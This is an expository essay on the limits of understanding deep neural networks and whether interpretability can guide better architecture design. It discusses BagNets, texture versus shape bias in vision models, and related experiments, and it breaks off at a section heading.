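# Why deep networks are poorly understood despite strong benchmark results, and how that limits the design of better architectures

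## The argument, and what it means to understand a network

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a piece of text, into an output through a long series of simple calculations. Engineers choose the calculations, but an automatic procedure called training sets the millions or billions of numbers that determine what they compute. The resulting programs recognise objects, translate and write software, often scoring very highly on standard tests, yet the people who build them frequently cannot explain how a program reached a given answer. This is unsatisfying for scientists and may also hinder engineers, because it is hard to say what a better network would look like without knowing how existing ones reach their answers.

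### Networks, training and benchmarks

Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, a review chapter for physicists, introduce the subject with a particle detector. Each particle leaves deposits of energy in the detector's sensors, and the task is to tell electrons from protons. The physicists have no explicit formula for this, but they do have a simulator that produces labelled examples. So they pick a flexible family of functions f, with a long list of adjustable numbers φ (the parameters, or weights), and look for the φ that gives the best predictions. A loss function defines "best". One choice is (y − f(x))², the squared gap between the correct label y, which is 0 for an electron and 1 for a proton, and the network's output for the sensor readings x. Training lowers R, the average loss over all the examples, in small steps known as gradient descent:

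φ(new) = φ(old) − λ∇R(φ(old))

The gradient ∇R points in the direction where the average loss rises fastest, the minus sign reverses it, and the learning rate λ sets the size of the step. The formula doesn't specify how the network should separate electrons from protons, so any weights that lower the loss are acceptable.

The family of functions comes from the architecture, which designers fix before training starts. It specifies which operations the network applies, in what order, and how they connect. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) list the architecture as one of four parts of any deep learning system, along with the data, the task (expressed as a loss) and the learning rule. Researchers can inspect all four, as well as every weight at every moment of training. Simon, Kunin and colleagues see complexity as the obstacle to explanation,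 because the parts interact in ways that nobody can follow just by inspecting them.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with known answers, which engineers keep apart from the training examples so that a network cannot score well by memorising. Benchmark accuracy is the share of questions the network answers correctly. ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, is the most important benchmark for the early part of this history. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) used the 2012 edition, which has 1.3 million training images, 50,000 for validation (comparing designs during development) and 100,000 for the final test. Researchers often report "top-5" results, which count an answer as correct if the true class is among the network's five highest-scoring guesses. In 2012 a deep network reduced the top-5 error to 16.4%, against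 about 26% for the runner-up, and most of the field turned to deep networks.

The winning design was a convolutional network, or CNN. Its basic part is a filter, a small grid of weights applied at every position of the image, so a pattern produces the same response wherever it occurs. Each layer applies a set of filters, replaces negative responses with zero and often keeps only the largest response in each small neighbourhood. The next layer applies its own filters to the result, so deeper layers combine information from larger areas of the image. The network's final output is one raw score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so logits of 2, 1 and 0 become roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

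Most language models use a different architecture, the transformer, which goes back to *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer keeps a list of numbers, a vector, for each position in the text and alternates two kinds of layer. Feed-forward layers process each position separately. Attention layers move information between positions, and they do it by computing three vectors per position: a query, a key and a value. To update one position, the layer multiplies that position's query with the keys of the positions available to it, which yields one matching score for each. Softmax converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and the position receives the average of the values under those weights. In matrix form, with Q, K and V holding the queries, keys and values,

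Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)V

where d is the length of a key; dividing by its square root corrects for the poorer results that unscaled products give when the vectors are long. This formula belongs to the architecture. Which positions end up exchanging what depends on the weights, and so on training.

### Three things people mean by understanding

The complaint that nobody understands deep networks can be about predicting their scores, describing their strategies or tracing their internal mechanisms. In practice, researchers can do one of these without being able to do the others, and the case for interpretability depends heavily on which of them they can't do.

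The field has done best at predicting scores. Simon and colleagues point to scaling laws, empirical formulas in which a large model's loss falls as a power of its size, its training data and the computation used to train it. Engineers already use them to decide how to divide a computing budget. But a scaling law doesn't describe how the model answers any particular question, and no existing theory can reliably derive the exponents in advance, so researchers have to measure them.

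A strategy is the rule by which a trained network gets from input to answer. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, explain the idea with two sorting programs, Quicksort and Mergesort, which follow different procedures and return the same list every time. No score could separate them. Networks are usually less perfect, and their mistakes can give a strategy away: two systems that work alike should fail on the same images, as well as equally often. The difficulty is that two accurate systems agree on most images by luck. If each is right 90% of the time and they err independently, both will be right or both wrong on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of images. Geirhos and colleagues therefore use a corrected measure,

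κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

which is 0 in this example if the two agree on 82% of images and 0.5 if they agree on 91%. They compared people with sixteen standard CNNs on altered pictures such as silhouettes and line drawings. The CNNs agreed with one another even more than people agreed with people, while agreement between CNNs and people was close to zero in two of the three experiments. Low agreement is good evidence of different strategies. High agreement proves less, since different procedures can share their failures.

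Mechanism is the most demanding of the three. It means an account of the internal steps that produce an output, accurate enough to predict the effect of changing one of them. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of research that looks for such accounts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into splitting a network into parts, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and testing the hypothesis. The most common test is an ablation, in which the researcher removes or disables a part and measures how much performance drops. An ablation alone does not explain what the part does. When Zeiler and Fergus retrained the 2012 network without two of its last layers, which held most of its weights, the top-5 error rose only from 18.1% to 22.4%. They found this surprising, but the experiment did not show what the layers had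 been doing.

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding more broadly, as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour or reach other practical goals, including "improved network design". That definition is sensible for an engineering field, but it makes it hard to judge whether understanding leads to better designs, because a design success would count as understanding by definition. The narrower test of predicting the effect of a change inside the network avoids this circularity.

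### The argument in four premises

The argument that ties understanding to design runs as follows.

1. A simple strategy that suffices for a benchmark can go unnoticed for years.
2. So accuracy on the benchmark does not reveal the strategy behind it.
3. Designers who do not know the strategy cannot tell which change would produce a better network.
4. So interpretability should guide design.

The evidence for premise 1 comes mainly from *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019), published seven years after deep networks became the leading method on that benchmark. The paper's network adds up evidence from small image patches, ignores how they fit together, and still reaches 87.6% top-5 accuracy. The premise would fail if practitioners had known all along how well such a strategy could do, or if 87.6% were too far below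 the leading networks' accuracy for "suffices" to be the right word. Readers sometimes infer too much from the premise, which says that a simple strategy can do the job and does not prove that other networks use it.

Premise 2 is close to a point of logic. The Gradient's *Shortcuts* describes a network that learns to tell stars from moons in pictures where the stars are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons are in the other two corners. Position and shape both solve the task, and a test set with the same layout cannot show which one the network uses. The same example also provides the best objection to the premise. When the experimenters moved the shapes to new corners, the network's answers changed, which revealed the shortcut without examining the network's internals. So the premise holds for accuracy on a single benchmark and gets weaker as the tests become more varied.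 It would also be much weaker if networks with similar scores generally worked in similar ways, and the close agreement among CNNs that Geirhos and colleagues measured is some evidence that they do.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3. Zeiler and Fergus made the point early, writing that without a clear understanding of how networks work, "the development of better models is reduced to trial-and-error". They built a tool that projects the activity inside a CNN back into the image to show which pattern set off a given response, and applied it to the 2012 winner. The filters in the first layer covered very fine and very coarse detail, with little in between. The second layer showed false patterns, which they traced to the first layer's stride of four pixels, the distance its filters moved at each step, because it sampled the image too sparsely. Zeiler and Fergus shrank the filters from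 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7, halved the stride, and retrained the network. Top-5 error on the validation images fell from 18.1% to 16.5%.

Zeiler and Fergus's result is a real but limited success for looking inside a network. They found a fault in how the first layers sampled the picture, which did not require knowing the strategy by which the network told one breed of dog from another. Their experiments also include no comparison with the same number of blind trials. Trial and error can identify better designs too, but only after a training run for each one, and one run took Zeiler and Fergus about 12 days on a single graphics card. Premise 3 is therefore partly a claim about the time and computation that trials require, and it is most convincing where each trial requires a lot of both and the space of possible changes is large. It would be strong evidence against the premise if people or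 programs, without any knowledge of strategy, found better designs than those informed by it.

Premise 4 does not follow from the others alone. Even if ignorance holds designers back, interpretability might fail to supply the missing knowledge, or might take too long or too much work to do so. The best-known advocate of using interpretability this way is Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI in 2019. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, written that year by Evan Hubinger, a fellow AI safety researcher, gives Hubinger's own reading of Olah's position. Olah hoped for a field of "deliberate design", in which researchers improve models by finding out why they work instead of trying techniques on benchmarks until something succeeds. On Hubinger's account, the main question is whether design based on interpretability can beat automated methods such as neural architecture search,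 in which a program generates and tests architectures by itself. Olah accepted that he would be wrong if it cannot. In that case premise 4 fails, though interpretability keeps its other uses, such as checking a finished model for faults.

### What the field reports about itself

Few researchers dispute the argument's description of current practice. Simon and colleagues write that engineers still train networks with methods "discovered largely through trial and error" and that theory plays little part in daily work. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen (2026), of Google DeepMind, calls much of the experimentation behind modern AI "alchemical" and observes that successful results mostly come from exploration and seldom confirm a prediction. Even the textbook procedure involves trial and error. Duarte and colleagues advise readers whose network does badly on new data to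 explore other architectures, learning rates and stopping points. Benchmarks and trial and error have produced a lot of progress, and these accounts don't establish whether working differently would have produced more.

Interpretability researchers have wider aims than improving architectures. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey and colleagues list engineering goals that include monitoring systems for signs of dangerous reasoning, editing what a model has learned, predicting how it will act in new situations, making training and everyday operation more efficient, and extracting scientific knowledge from it. In their conclusion, they write that mechanistic understanding "could" lead to more efficient architectures. They acknowledge that developers generally train, evaluate and debug modern systems with techniques that do not rely on understanding their inner workings,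 and that critics fault the field for not comparing its tools with simpler alternatives. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the field as "pre-paradigmatic", with many intriguing results but no agreed framework.

Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools and so has a stake in the matter, is more confident. Its February 2026 essay, *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, compares training to an extremely expensive lottery ticket and calls the usual routine "guess-and-check". The company's remedy differs from Olah's in a way that matters for premise 4. It wants to use interpretability to control what a model learns from each training example, rather than to write networks by hand. Success would show that understanding improves training, but would provide little evidence about architecture.

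Two views reject the conclusion for different reasons. Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods that exploit growing computing power, especially search and learning, have repeatedly outperformed systems built on human understanding and will continue to do so. Simon and colleagues agree that something better should replace trial and error, but they expect design guidance to come mainly from a mathematical theory of training, complemented by the study of trained networks.

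## BagNets: classifying ImageNet from small patches

A network built by Brendel and Bethge provides evidence that a simple strategy can escape notice. They modelled it on the programs that deep learning replaced, which counted small visual features in a photograph and ignored their positions. Their network is a modern CNN with nearly the same restriction.

### Bag-of-features models

The older programs used an idea from text processing. A bag-of-words program describes a document by counting how often each word from a fixed vocabulary occurs in it. The vocabulary leaves out very common words and treats near-synonyms as one entry. The list of counts, called the term vector, doesn't record word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have the same term vector. For many purposes this does no harm, since documents such as a recipe and a match report also differ in the words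 they use.

A visual word is the image counterpart of a word. It is a cluster of similar small image features, such as patches of striped fur. A bag-of-features model counts how many features in a new image belong to each cluster and passes the counts to a classifier. According to Brendel and Bethge, these models and their extensions were the most successful approach to large-scale object recognition before deep learning, with up to 75% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet.

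Their decisions are easy to explain if the classifier is linear. The score for a class c is then

s(c) = w(c,1)n(1) + w(c,2)n(2) + … + w(c,K)n(K)

where n(k) is the number of times visual word k occurs in the picture and w(c,k) is the weight it carries for that class. One more wheel adds the same amount to the score for "bicycle" whether or not the picture also contains a saddle. In an ordinary deep network the effect of the wheel can depend on everything else in the picture, which is a large part of what makes the network's decisions hard to trace.

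### From ResNet-50 to BagNet

Brendel and Bethge started from ResNet-50, a widely used CNN with 50 layers, and restricted how much of the picture could influence each of its units. The region of the input that can influence a unit is the unit's receptive field. If the units of one layer have receptive fields r pixels wide, and neighbouring units sit j pixels apart in the original image, then a k×k filter on top of them produces units with receptive fields of

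r(new) = r + (k − 1)j

A 3×3 filter widens the receptive field by 2j pixels, where j is the spacing, in image pixels, between neighboring positions in the filter's input. This spacing doubles wherever the network halves its resolution. Starting from one pixel, five successive 3×3 filters with spacings of 1, 1, 2, 4 and 8 give receptive fields 3, 5, 9, 17 and 33 pixels wide. A 1×1 filter does not widen the field, because it only combines values at a single position.

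ResNet-50 contains enough 3×3 filters for its top units to respond to the whole picture. Brendel and Bethge replaced most of these filters with 1×1 filters and changed a few strides to make BagNet-9, BagNet-17 and BagNet-33. The number is the width in pixels of the largest patch the network can integrate over, according to *bag of local features models*, the page for their code. A 33-by-33-pixel patch covers only 2.2% of a 224-by-224-pixel input.

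A BagNet describes each patch with 2,048 numbers, and a linear classifier turns them into an evidence score for each of the 1,000 classes. The scores for a class across the overlapping patches form a heatmap over the picture. The network averages each heatmap to get the logit for that class, and the logits go directly into the softmax.

Suppose an invented picture has four patches and there are only two classes, with the following evidence:

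| Patch | Evidence for "cat" | Evidence for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Pointed ear | 4 | 1 |
| Brown fur | 1 | 2 |
| Carpet | 0 | 0 |
| Whiskers | 3 | 1 |
| Average (logit) | 2 | 1 |

Softmax turns logits of 2 and 1 into probabilities of 0.73 for "cat" and 0.27 for "dog". Now put the carpet at the top, the whiskers next and the ear at the bottom. Each column contains the same four numbers in a different order, so the averages and the probabilities stay exactly as they were. (Cutting up a real photograph would alter the result slightly, because new patches would appear across the seams.)

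The strategy is simple only in how it combines patches. A deep network still processes each patch, and a BagNet does not explain how that network recognises a whisker. Brendel and Bethge say this explicitly and use "interpretability" only for the step from patches to the whole image. That step is close to literal counting. When they replaced every evidence score with 1 if it exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise, top-5 accuracy stayed within three or four points of the original for some thresholds.

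A standard ImageNet training script with default settings was enough to train BagNets. They process about 155 images per second, compared with 570 for ResNet-50, the network they are based on, because their layers shrink the image less.

### How well the strategy does

With 17-pixel patches, a BagNet reaches 80.5% top-5 accuracy, about the level of AlexNet, the CNN that won the ImageNet competition in 2012. With 33-pixel patches, it reaches 87.6%. Top-5 accuracy is lenient because it allows five guesses per picture. Top-1 accuracy counts only the first guess, and it shows larger gaps between the networks. The BagNet figures below come from *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025), and the others come from *ImageNet-Hard* (Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023). VGG-16 is a 16-layer CNN that came out between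 AlexNet and ResNet-50.

| Network | Top-1 accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 41.4% |
| BagNet-17 | 55.1% |
| AlexNet | 56.2% |
| BagNet-33 | 61.3% |
| VGG-16 | 71.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.8% |

BagNet-33 misclassifies 39% of the images and ResNet-50 misclassifies 24%, so restricting the network to small patches causes about 60% more errors. Local evidence is enough to beat AlexNet, the network that converted the field to deep learning, but BagNet-33 falls well short of ResNet-50, from which Brendel and Bethge derived it.

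BagNets score each patch separately, which made it possible to search the validation images for the patches that contributed most to each class. They often recognised the tench, a large fish, from human fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. Fingers are a good clue on ImageNet but would be useless for identifying a tench in a pond. BagNets identified book jackets by the text on the cover, which led to confusion with printed T-shirts and websites. They relied on beaks to recognise flamingos, although storks have similar ones. For grooms, the strongest evidence was the place where the suit meets the neck.

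Some mistakes that look absurd given the whole picture are understandable from the individual patches. For example, both BagNet-33 and VGG-16 labelled a picture of a cleaver as a Granny Smith apple. The patches that gave BagNet-33 the strongest evidence for this label showed the edges of green cucumber pieces, which look like apple when nothing else is visible. However, the heatmaps mostly ignored backgrounds such as the forest behind a deer, so a model can classify images from small patches without relying on the background.

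### Whether ordinary networks add up patches

BagNets can classify ImageNet images by adding up evidence from small patches, but other networks don't necessarily work this way. VGG-16 and ResNet-50, for example, can relate distant parts of an image. Brendel and Bethge ran several tests of whether such networks also add up local evidence, and some of these tests are much stronger than others.

Brendel and Bethge first correlated the logits of each BagNet with those of VGG-16. The correlation rose from 0.70 for 9-pixel patches to 0.79 for 17 and 0.88 for 33. This is weak evidence, since any two decent classifiers trained on the same labels will tend to give high scores to the same classes, and Brendel and Bethge treat it only as a first hint. The networks also had high error rates on the same classes, but this is similarly weak evidence because some classes are hard for any classifier.

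Next they scrambled pictures with an algorithm for synthesising textures. It produces a new picture in which the network's features occur together as often as in the original, but not in the same places. For two features i and j, it matches the sum over all positions p,

G(i,j) = Σ F(i,p)F(j,p)

where F(i,p) is the response of feature i at position p. Summing over p discards location. VGG-16 classified 90.1% of the original pictures correctly and still managed 79.4% after this treatment, although people found many of the results hard to recognise. The test favours VGG somewhat, because the algorithm preserves statistics of the kind of features VGG computes. It also says nothing about deeper networks, since the synthesis does not work with ResNets or with DenseNets (another family of very deep CNNs), for reasons that researchers had not fully worked out.

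A better test uses the arithmetic of addition. In the invented example, blanking out the ear lowers the "cat" logit by 1 and blanking out the whiskers lowers it by 0.75. Blanking out both must lower it by 1.75. In general, let ℓ(x) be the logit for picture x, and let δ₁, δ₂ and so on be changes to separate parts of the picture. A BagNet with patches of q pixels satisfies

ℓ(x) − ℓ(x + Σδᵢ) = Σ[ℓ(x) − ℓ(x + δᵢ)]

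as long as more than q pixels separate the changes. The left side is the effect of making all the changes together, and the right side is the sum of their separate effects. A network that relates an ear to whiskers on the other side of the face would break the equation, because the ear would be worth more when the whiskers are there too.

Brendel and Bethge divided pictures into square patches and masked every second patch in every second row with its average colour. They then correlated the effect of masking all these patches at once with the sum of the effects of masking each one alone. Masking them all removed about a quarter of each picture, enough to hide many of the parts that identify the object. VGG-16 showed little interaction between parts more than 30 pixels apart, but the interactions were stronger in deeper, more accurate networks. This test is more informative than the logit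 correlations because it tests a prediction about what happens when the input changes, and that prediction could have failed for VGG-16.

In their last test, Brendel and Bethge checked whether ordinary networks depend on the same parts of a picture as BagNets. They masked the 100 squares of 8×8 pixels that a heatmap ranked as most important, about 13% of the picture, and recorded the probability the network still gave its original answer. A lower probability means the heatmap found the parts that mattered. They compared BagNet heatmaps with those from four attribution methods, which use a network's own weights to estimate how much each pixel contributed to its answer.

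| Network under test | Saliency | Integrated gradients | LRP | DeepLIFT | BagNet-17 heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.369 | 0.250 | 0.326 | 0.162 | 0.151 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.528 | 0.492 | 0.545 | 0.379 | 0.263 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.614 | 0.479 | 0.371 |
| DenseNet-169 | 0.589 | 0.515 | 0.571 | 0.423 | 0.326 |

BagNet-9 and BagNet-17 found the important regions better than any of the attribution methods, even though their heatmaps used no information about the network under test. BagNet-33 beat all of them except DeepLIFT on VGG-16. So all these networks rely on many of the same small regions. Masking those regions together cannot show whether the networks add up the evidence from them. ResNet-152 kept more than twice as much confidence as VGG-16 after the same squares were masked.

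Together, the tests make a good case that VGG-16 works much like a BagNet and a weaker case for the deeper networks. Brendel and Bethge go further, suggesting that deep networks improved on the old bag-of-features models mostly through "better fine-tuning" and not through a different kind of decision. The results for ResNets and DenseNets could fit this view if the deeper networks use local features larger than 33 pixels, or if they combine small features nonlinearly. Neither would require information about the object's overall shape, but a network that combines features nonlinearly would no longer be a bag of features with a linear classifier.

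The local account is compatible with adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a classifier. Changing a single pixel can sometimes change the answer for the whole image, and this could happen in a BagNet too, because one pixel lies inside several overlapping patches and nothing in the architecture limits how much evidence a patch can contribute to the average.

### Testing arrangement directly

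Brendel and Bethge mostly altered pictures and observed the network's output. Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2022), in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, instead rearranged the features inside a network, which avoids cutting objects into pieces with artificial edges. They trained a CNN with small receptive fields, froze its weights, and trained a second network on top that could combine features from the whole picture. The features kept their original positions in one version and were rearranged by a fixed shuffle in another.

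On ImageNet, the second network improved accuracy a little when the features were in their original positions and not at all when they were shuffled, so the gain came from their spatial arrangement. The gain was large on a collection of about 75,000 hand-drawn sketches, which have outlines but no surface detail. CNNs can evidently learn spatial relations when they help with the task, but on ImageNet they help only modestly.

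That average covers large differences between classes. Farahat and colleagues took networks trained with features in place, shuffled the features at test time, and measured the fraction of its score each class kept. For networks built on 11-pixel features, the fraction ranged from 0.05 to 0.91. Zebras, brain coral and rapeseed fields, which have distinctive surfaces, lost little, while water towers, electric locomotives and horse carts lost much. A single network can treat one class almost as a bag of features and depend heavily on arrangement for another, so a claim about "the strategy" of a CNN may be too coarse to be true or false.

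Farahat and colleagues also found that receptive fields wider than 47 pixels brought little further benefit, even for sketches, and they found no evidence that the networks captured an object's global shape. CNNs seem to use spatial arrangement to build medium-sized features, each covering perhaps 4 or 5% of the picture, and then pool them. This supports the idea that deeper networks differ from BagNets partly because their local features are larger.

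In 2025, Doshi and colleagues devised a stricter test that a network cannot pass using a local strategy. They used an image generator to make pairs of pictures from the same 16 square pieces, arranged to form, for example, a wolf in one picture and an elephant in the other. A network scores a point only if it labels both correctly, so guessing among the nine categories succeeds on about one pair in 81. The BagNets scored between 1.4% and 5.5%, close to chance, which confirms that they ignore arrangement and rules out the possibility that the seams between pieces reveal the answer. ResNet-50 scored 16.7%, which is better but still poor. The pictures are synthetic paintings, so a network might also fail because the style is unfamiliar.

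The 86 networks in the test included vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and use attention to pass information between any two of them. Access to the whole picture did not guarantee good results. ViT-B/16, a vision transformer trained on labelled pictures, scored 23.6%, while SigLIP, a model of the same size and type that learned by matching pictures with text, scored 77.8%. Here the two models used very different strategies despite nearly equal ImageNet accuracies of 76.4% and 75.0%.

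Doshi and colleagues then intervened in the attention layers of DINOv2, a transformer trained on unlabelled images that scored 61.1%. The score collapsed when they let each patch in the middle layers receive information only from patches one or two steps away, but it barely changed when they blocked those neighbours and left the distant patches. This is direct evidence that DINOv2 uses long-range relations.

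Other transformers behave more like bag-of-features models. In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021), Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues shuffled the patches of ImageNet pictures and found that transformers kept their accuracy better than CNNs did. Even a transformer with no information about patch positions did reasonably well. Earlier research described in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) found a related weakness in CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. CLIP treats both picture and caption as unordered collections of concepts, so it often fails to attach an attribute, such as a colour, to the right object.

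### How little of a picture is enough

BagNets classify an image using evidence from every patch. Later researchers removed most of each image and found that networks could often still classify it.

*Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) gradually masked the pixels that mattered least to a network's confidence, for as long as the confidence stayed above a threshold. For Inception v3, a CNN with a top-1 accuracy of 77.5%, an average of 9% of the pixels was enough for 90% confidence. Many of these pixels were near the border and outside the object. A picture of a pizza kept its label because of the plate's outline and the table, and one of a traffic light because of some sky.

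To test whether the network was simply overconfident about meaningless dots, Carter and colleagues trained new networks on pictures reduced to 10% of their pixels. These networks reached 71.4% accuracy on validation pictures reduced in the same way, so the remaining pixels do carry information about the class. Some of that information may come from the selection, however, because the procedure used a network's response to the full picture, and the positions of the remaining pixels could hint at that response.

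Carter and colleagues tested networks on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny pictures in ten classes. One network classified 94.8% of the pictures correctly from the 5% of pixels that the procedure had chosen for it. A second network with the same architecture and training data, but different random starting weights, managed only 25.8% on the same pixels. Yet new networks trained on such pixels did well, even when the pixels had been chosen for a network with a different architecture. The benchmark evidently contains many patterns that are each enough to classify the pictures, and networks learn different ones, so finding one sufficient pattern is little evidence of which pattern a particular network uses.

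Taesiri and colleagues gave each network 324 rectangular crops of a picture, at different positions and zoom levels, and counted the network as correct if any crop produced the right label. AlexNet's accuracy rose from 56.2% to 90.0%. Random guessing would get 32.4% with so many attempts, but luck explains little of the rise, because AlexNet still reached 85.2% with only the 36 most useful crops, when guessing would get 3.6%. These accuracies are upper bounds, since picking the right crop requires knowing the answer. Taesiri and colleagues propose that newer networks may have improved largely by finding the informative region, and less by describing it better. That would be another simple strategy, though very different from a BagNet's averaging over all patches. So far the evidence shows that this strategy could work, but not that networks use it.

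Results from hiding random parts of a picture are harder to interpret. With half of the 16-pixel squares blacked out, Naseer and colleagues measured 0.1% accuracy for ResNet-50 and 70% for a transformer of similar size. Another transformer still reached about 60% with four fifths of the picture hidden. But any 33-pixel window touches at least nine of the squares, and the chance that all nine are visible is about 1 in 500. Almost every local patch therefore contains an artificial black edge, and a BagNet would probably fail too, so ResNet-50's failure doesn't show that it needs the whole object.

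Large receptive fields can reduce how much of a picture a network needs to recognise an object. Farahat and colleagues cropped pictures repeatedly, keeping three quarters of the width and height each time, until the network no longer recognised the object. CNNs with receptive fields covering the whole picture could recognise objects from smaller crops than CNNs with 11-pixel fields. They could recognise a zebra from its face alone, while the 11-pixel networks often had to combine weak evidence from a larger area. So recognising an object from a small part does not by itself show that a network works like a BagNet.

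### What had gone unnoticed

Most of the components of BagNets already existed by 2019. Researchers had fed features from deep networks into bag-of-features classifiers. A 2015 method for locating objects used the same averaging and linear classifier, although its features drew on the whole picture. In 2017 another group restricted the early features to regions of 14 pixels and matched the accuracy of ResNets, but they added a nonlinear network on top. Brendel and Bethge say they know of no earlier work comparing how bag-of-features models and deep networks make decisions.

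The strategy was well known and had been the leading method a decade earlier, but people did not know how well it would work with learned features, or how closely a respected network such as VGG-16 resembled it. Brendel said in Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* that there had obviously been a leap from the older models, but "the leap is not as far as some people may have hoped for".

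How Brendel and Bethge found this complicates the case for interpretability. They built a network that could not use spatial relations and ran the benchmark, rather than examining the weights of a trained CNN. This took a hypothesis, a modified architecture and an ordinary training run, which is hard to distinguish from good trial and error. They needed more thorough tests only afterwards, to establish how far other networks resembled theirs.

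Brendel and Bethge argue that architectures, training and tasks do too little to make networks learn how the parts of an object relate. A designer who believes that high ImageNet accuracy already requires this knowledge has no reason to look for a network that acquires it. The neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte similarly told Quanta Magazine that existing architectures can combine local features into global patterns, but that training on standard pictures does not make this happen automatically.

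If so, the architecture may not be what needs to change. Brendel and Bethge recommend new tasks that local features cannot solve, with BagNets as a baseline. On a new benchmark, the accuracy of BagNets with 9, 17 and 33-pixel patches would show how much a network can achieve at each scale without relating distant parts of the image. The two ViT-B/16 models that Doshi and colleagues tested also suggest that training matters, since they have nearly the same architecture but very different sensitivity to arrangement. They differ in both training data and training objective, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two.

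BagNets led to new architectures for security. An attacker can make a classifier give the wrong answer by placing a sticker in a scene or altering a small block of pixels. In an ordinary CNN, the sticker can affect every unit in the top layer, but with small receptive fields it affects only the units whose patches overlap it. A sticker 32 pixels wide can overlap at most 48 × 48 of the 208 × 208 possible positions of a 17-pixel patch, or about 5%, so the evidence from the rest is unchanged. *PatchGuard* (2020) combines small receptive fields with masking, which is necessary because a few corrupted patches with very large scores could still dominate a plain average.

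*Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2021) also replaces most 3×3 filters with 1×1 filters, as BagNets do. The goal is a certificate, which is a proof that no attack confined to a patch of a given size can change the answer for a particular picture. The proof gets easier as the region affected by the patch gets smaller, and a small receptive field keeps that region small. Brendel and Bethge had restricted the receptive field to make decisions easier to explain, and they also suggested using BagNets on medical images, where it matters which spot led to a diagnosis. Their 2019 experiments had not tested the restriction as a defence against patch attacks. It reduces accuracy because the network can't use the information a wider view would provide.

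## Texture or shape: an explanation of vision networks that was revised

BagNets show that small patches are enough for a good ImageNet score, but not which features ordinary CNNs use. For years most researchers believed that early layers detect edges, later layers combine the edges into parts such as wheels, and the network finally recognises a car by its shape. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) called this the shape hypothesis in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, and argued instead for the texture hypothesis, that surface patterns such as fur matter more than overall form. Their explanation became very influential, and their test became the usual way to measure whether a vision network is biased towards texture or shape. In 2025 a re-examination concluded that the texture hypothesis was mistaken, and researchers were still arguing about it in 2026.

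### Pictures with conflicting cues

Geirhos and colleagues first tested CNNs on pictures with the texture removed. The networks recognised far fewer silhouettes and line drawings than people did, but this was weak evidence that they relied on texture, because networks trained on photographs tend to do badly on any unfamiliar kind of picture. A better test needed fairly natural pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another.

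They made such pictures with style transfer, an algorithm that redraws one image with the texture of another. They combined 160 photographs of objects with 48 pictures of textures, covering 16 everyday categories, to produce 1,280 images, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Manufactured objects often have no distinctive surface, so a "bottle texture" was a picture of many bottles side by side. All four CNNs had classified every source picture correctly, so they could recognise each cue when it appeared alone.

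Ten people saw each combination for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern that limited further visual processing, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The score counts only answers that match one of the two cues:

shape share = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

| Observer | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
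| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

The score is the share of shape answers among all shape and texture answers, so it doesn't show how often a network gives neither. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) tested a ResNet-50 that chose the shape in 11.7% of the pictures and the texture in 48.4%, for a score of 19.5%. It chose something else in the remaining 40%.

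Geirhos and colleagues then gave every ImageNet photograph the style of a randomly chosen painting. The style was unrelated to the object shown, so a network trained on these images had to rely on something other than texture. Small patches were no longer enough to identify the object. A BagNet with 9-pixel patches reached 70.0% top-5 accuracy on ordinary ImageNet but only 10.0% when trained and tested on the stylised version, where ResNet-50 still reached 79.0%. Retraining ResNet-50 on the stylised images raised its shape share on the conflict pictures from 22% to 81%. Because the architecture was the same, Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the texture bias was "not by design but induced by ImageNet training data".

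The retraining also produced better networks. A ResNet-50 trained on both kinds of picture, then further on ordinary ones, improved slightly on ImageNet, from 76.1% to 76.7% top-1 accuracy. It improved more at locating objects, from 70.7 to 75.1 on a standard 100-point measure. Without the further training, it was much more robust to noise, fog and similar corruptions, but lost 1.5 points of accuracy on clean pictures. A hypothesis about the network's strategy had thus led to a successful change, which fits the case for interpretability, although the change was to the training pictures rather than the architecture.

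### Removing one cue at a time

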